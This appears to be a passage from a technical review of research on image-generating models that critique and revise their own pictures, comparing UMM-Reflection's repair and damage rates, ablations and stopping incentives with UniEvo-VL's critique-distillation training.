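The middle term still directly rewards revising in several rounds. Fan and colleagues included it because they wanted the model to correct its work over multiple rounds. UMM-Reflection is further from Meta's account of Muse Image than AlphaGRPO is, because its demonstrations and reward both encouraged revision.

### Repairs, damage and knowing when to stop

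On GenEval's 553 prompts, reinforcement learning tripled the repair rate. The counts in this table follow from the published rates.

| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first pictures | 170 | 154 |
| Repaired | 35 (20.6%) | 100 (64.9%) |
| Right first pictures | 383 | 399 |
| Damaged | 25 (6.5%) | 35 (8.8%) |
| Right at the end | 393 | 464 |

With equal weight for each of GenEval's six categories, the final score rose from 72 to 84. About 73% of the trained model's first pictures were right on that measure, so the identity for repair and damage gives

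gain = 0.27 × 0.649 − 0.73 × 0.088 ≈ 0.11

which matches the measured gain of 11 points from revision.

The trained model also damaged more pictures that were already correct than its imitation-trained parent did, mainly because it edited more. It made all three permitted edits every time, while the parent averaged 1.65. When the researchers forced the parent to make three edits, its damage rate rose to 9.7%, slightly above the trained model's.

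In one failure, the prompt specified four giraffes and the first picture had four. The model counted three and gave an instruction to add another. It still counted three in every later round, though the picture by then had five.

The model never stops early because of how it is rewarded. Declaring a right picture done earns nothing extra, and declaring a wrong one done lowers the reward by 0.5, so stopping is worthwhile only if the model is certain. When the researchers added a bonus for stopping correctly and a penalty for editing a right picture, stopping became worthwhile whenever the model was more than 50% confident, and it began to stop too soon. Of its 116 final failures, 112 were wrong pictures that it had declared done. After the same amount of training, it scored 79 instead of 82.

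Deciding more accurately when to stop revising would improve the results a lot. If UMM-Reflection had left all 399 correct pictures alone and still made its 100 repairs, about 90% of its final pictures would have been correct.

The verifier used in training also produces the GenEval score, so the model may have learned some of that verifier's quirks. This probably does not explain the whole gain, because scores also rose on benchmarks that were not used in the reinforcement learning. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.74 on WISE, from 0.79 to 0.83 on OneIG-Bench, and from 0.50 to 0.55 on T2I-CompBench++, which tests combinations of objects, attributes and positions.

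On GenEval, accuracy on positions rose from 55% to 89% between the first picture and the last, but accuracy on counting stayed at 67.5%. Counting prompts made up almost a quarter of the training set, and position prompts over two-fifths, so a lack of counting examples does not explain the failure. The model had learned to add, remove and move objects, but not to produce an exact number of them reliably.

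### What each ingredient contributes

Fan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The scores are GenEval averages out of 100.

| Version of BAGEL | First picture | Final picture | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, imposed loop | 71 | 77 | 27.6% | 3.6% |
| Imitation | 70 | 72 | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| Imitation, forced to make three edits | 70 | 72 | 28.8% | 9.7% |
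| Imitation, then reinforcement learning for pictures only | 71 | 73 | 22.8% | 7.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning for text only | 71 | 78 | 49.4% | 10.1% |
| UMM-Reflection (both) | 73 | 84 | 64.9% | 8.8% |
| Reinforcement learning for single pictures, best of four | 76 | 80 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

An imposed loop raised untrained BAGEL's score by 5 points before rounding, more than imitation did. After imitation, the model fixed fewer wrong pictures and spoiled more right ones than untrained BAGEL did in its loop. But *UniT* found untrained BAGEL unfit for such a loop because it tended to describe what the prompt asked for instead of what the picture showed. The findings may differ because *UniT* kept adding pictures to the model's context, and image quality fell as they accumulated, whereas the untrained model in Fan and colleagues' test saw only the request and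 the current picture.

Even if the demonstrations made revision worse, this cold start taught the model the format that reinforcement learning then used, and 95% of the imitation model's outputs followed it. But the experiment cannot show that the cold start was necessary, because no comparison applies the same reinforcement learning to BAGEL without the demonstrations. AlphaGRPO and Reason-Reflect-Refine both improved revision without such demonstrations.

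Training only the text brought the score to 78, and training only the pictures brought it to 73, so most of the benefit came from learning what to write. In a separate test, the researchers made a single edit to each of the 154 wrong first pictures, using the same image generator and random noise and varying only the instruction. Repeating the original request fixed 20.5% of the pictures. The imitation model's instructions fixed 21.4%, and the trained model's fixed 48.4%. Instructions written by a rule that spelled out every requirement fixed only 27.6%, so the trained model had learned to do more than state the request in full.

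Best-of-four used the same number of pictures and reached 80, even though its generator had been through its own reinforcement learning and drew better first pictures. This comparison probably understates what best-of-N can do, because BAGEL itself chose the winner and was biased by position. It picked the first or third picture in 465 of 553 cases, although the order was random. Revision still has an advantage on hard prompts. UMM-Reflection repaired 60% of the pictures for the 62 prompts on which untrained BAGEL failed all four times.

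The researchers also removed the bonus for extra improvement. The repair rate hardly changed, at 61.7%. But the first picture's score fell from 73 to 63, and the final score fell to 79. The bonus does not reward first pictures, so their lower score must be a side effect of changing weights that the model uses for both drawing and editing. One run is not enough to tell whether the bonus normally prevents this drop.

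A stronger critic did not close the gap. The score reached 79 when GPT-5.5 inspected the pictures and untrained BAGEL edited them. GPT-5.5 accepted 67 of the 163 wrong first pictures unchanged. Some of those may have looked right to a careful viewer and failed only by the verifier's standards, which UMM-Reflection had learned to meet.

### Repairs the model could already make

According to the training log, a single attempt repaired a wrong picture 23% of the time during the first 50 updates of reinforcement learning, when the model was still close to the imitation-trained model it started from. But for 78% of the wrong pictures, at least one of the 16 attempts succeeded, so GRPO usually had a success to reinforce and failures to compare it with.

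In the second half of training, a single repair attempt succeeded 70% of the time, and at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 97% of the wrong pictures. Fan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model choose good repairs more reliably but did not create a new capability.

That explains most of the improvement, but perhaps not all of it. If every picture had the same 23% chance of repair at the start, 16 attempts would have fixed about 98% of them. They actually fixed 78%, so some pictures were far harder than others. By the end, the share with no successful attempt had fallen from 22% to 3%. The early model might have fixed those hard pictures if given hundreds of attempts, but there is no way to tell from the log.

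The researchers also used linear probes like those in the studies of text models to predict whether a picture would pass the verifier. The best probe's ROC-AUC was 0.804 for untrained BAGEL, 0.807 after imitation and 0.815 after reinforcement learning. Features from two separate image-recognition models gave only about 0.55. Untrained BAGEL already had a fairly good internal signal of whether a picture would pass, and training barely changed it.

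Among pictures that began wrong, the share in the region the probes associated with success rose from 34% to 62% over three rounds. For the imitation model, it rose from 36% to 42%.

Fan and colleagues write that the model already knows whether its image is correct and that reinforcement learning "teaches it to act on that knowledge". The evidence only partly supports this. A model that acted on that knowledge would leave correct images alone, but UMM-Reflection edits every image three times. The instruction-swapping test suggests only that the model learned to write instructions its own image generator can carry out.

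Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's judgement, as in Janus-Pro-R1 and Reason-Reflect-Refine, which both rewarded correct verdicts. UMM-Reflection only penalized the model for stopping at a wrong picture, so the model could avoid the penalty by never stopping.

### Training the critique into the generator

A developer can also use criticism during training to make later revision less necessary. Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, did this with the image generator Qwen-Image-2512:

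1. The generator draws a picture from a prompt.
2. A separate critic inspects it. If the picture is right, the program moves on to the next prompt. If it is wrong, the program rewrites the prompt to stress the fault. For a request for two red cups that produced three, the new prompt would insist on exactly two.
3. A slowly updated copy of the generator, called the teacher, sees the new prompt, while the generator itself sees only the original. Training moves the generator's denoising predictions towards the teacher's.

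The quantity that training reduces is, in simplified form,

loss = average of (generator's prediction from original prompt − teacher's prediction from new prompt)²

The method uses no reward and no corrected pictures. The model learns by imitating a better-informed copy, so this is not reinforcement learning. In a stricter version, the program first draws a picture from the new prompt and discards the example unless the critic accepts the result. This table shows the stricter version's scores with and without one round of revision at run time. GenEval2 is a harder successor to GenEval, scored out of 100.

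| Test | Before training, first picture | Before training, revised | After training, first picture | After training, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.748 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.848 |
| GenEval2 | 31.9 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Lettering | 0.769 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.803 |

On GenEval, the trained generator's first picture was nearly as good as the untrained generator's revised one. Revision removed about 31% of the remaining errors before training and about 16% afterwards, perhaps because training had already dealt with the faults that were easiest to fix. On GenEval2, revision was as useful after training as before.

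A model trained this way might revise less often because its first pictures had improved, so the number of visible revisions is a poor guide to how much it has learned from criticism.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the critic. Without the stricter filter, the Qwen critic raised the GenEval score to 0.808 but slightly lowered the scores for GenEval2 and lettering. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna as the critic, the GenEval score reached 0.882, but that result is harder to call self-improvement because the criticism came from another company's model.

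Training also lowered scores by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the generator had handled well at the start. Wu and colleagues skip every picture that the critic accepts, so the generator gets no practice in preserving what it already does well.
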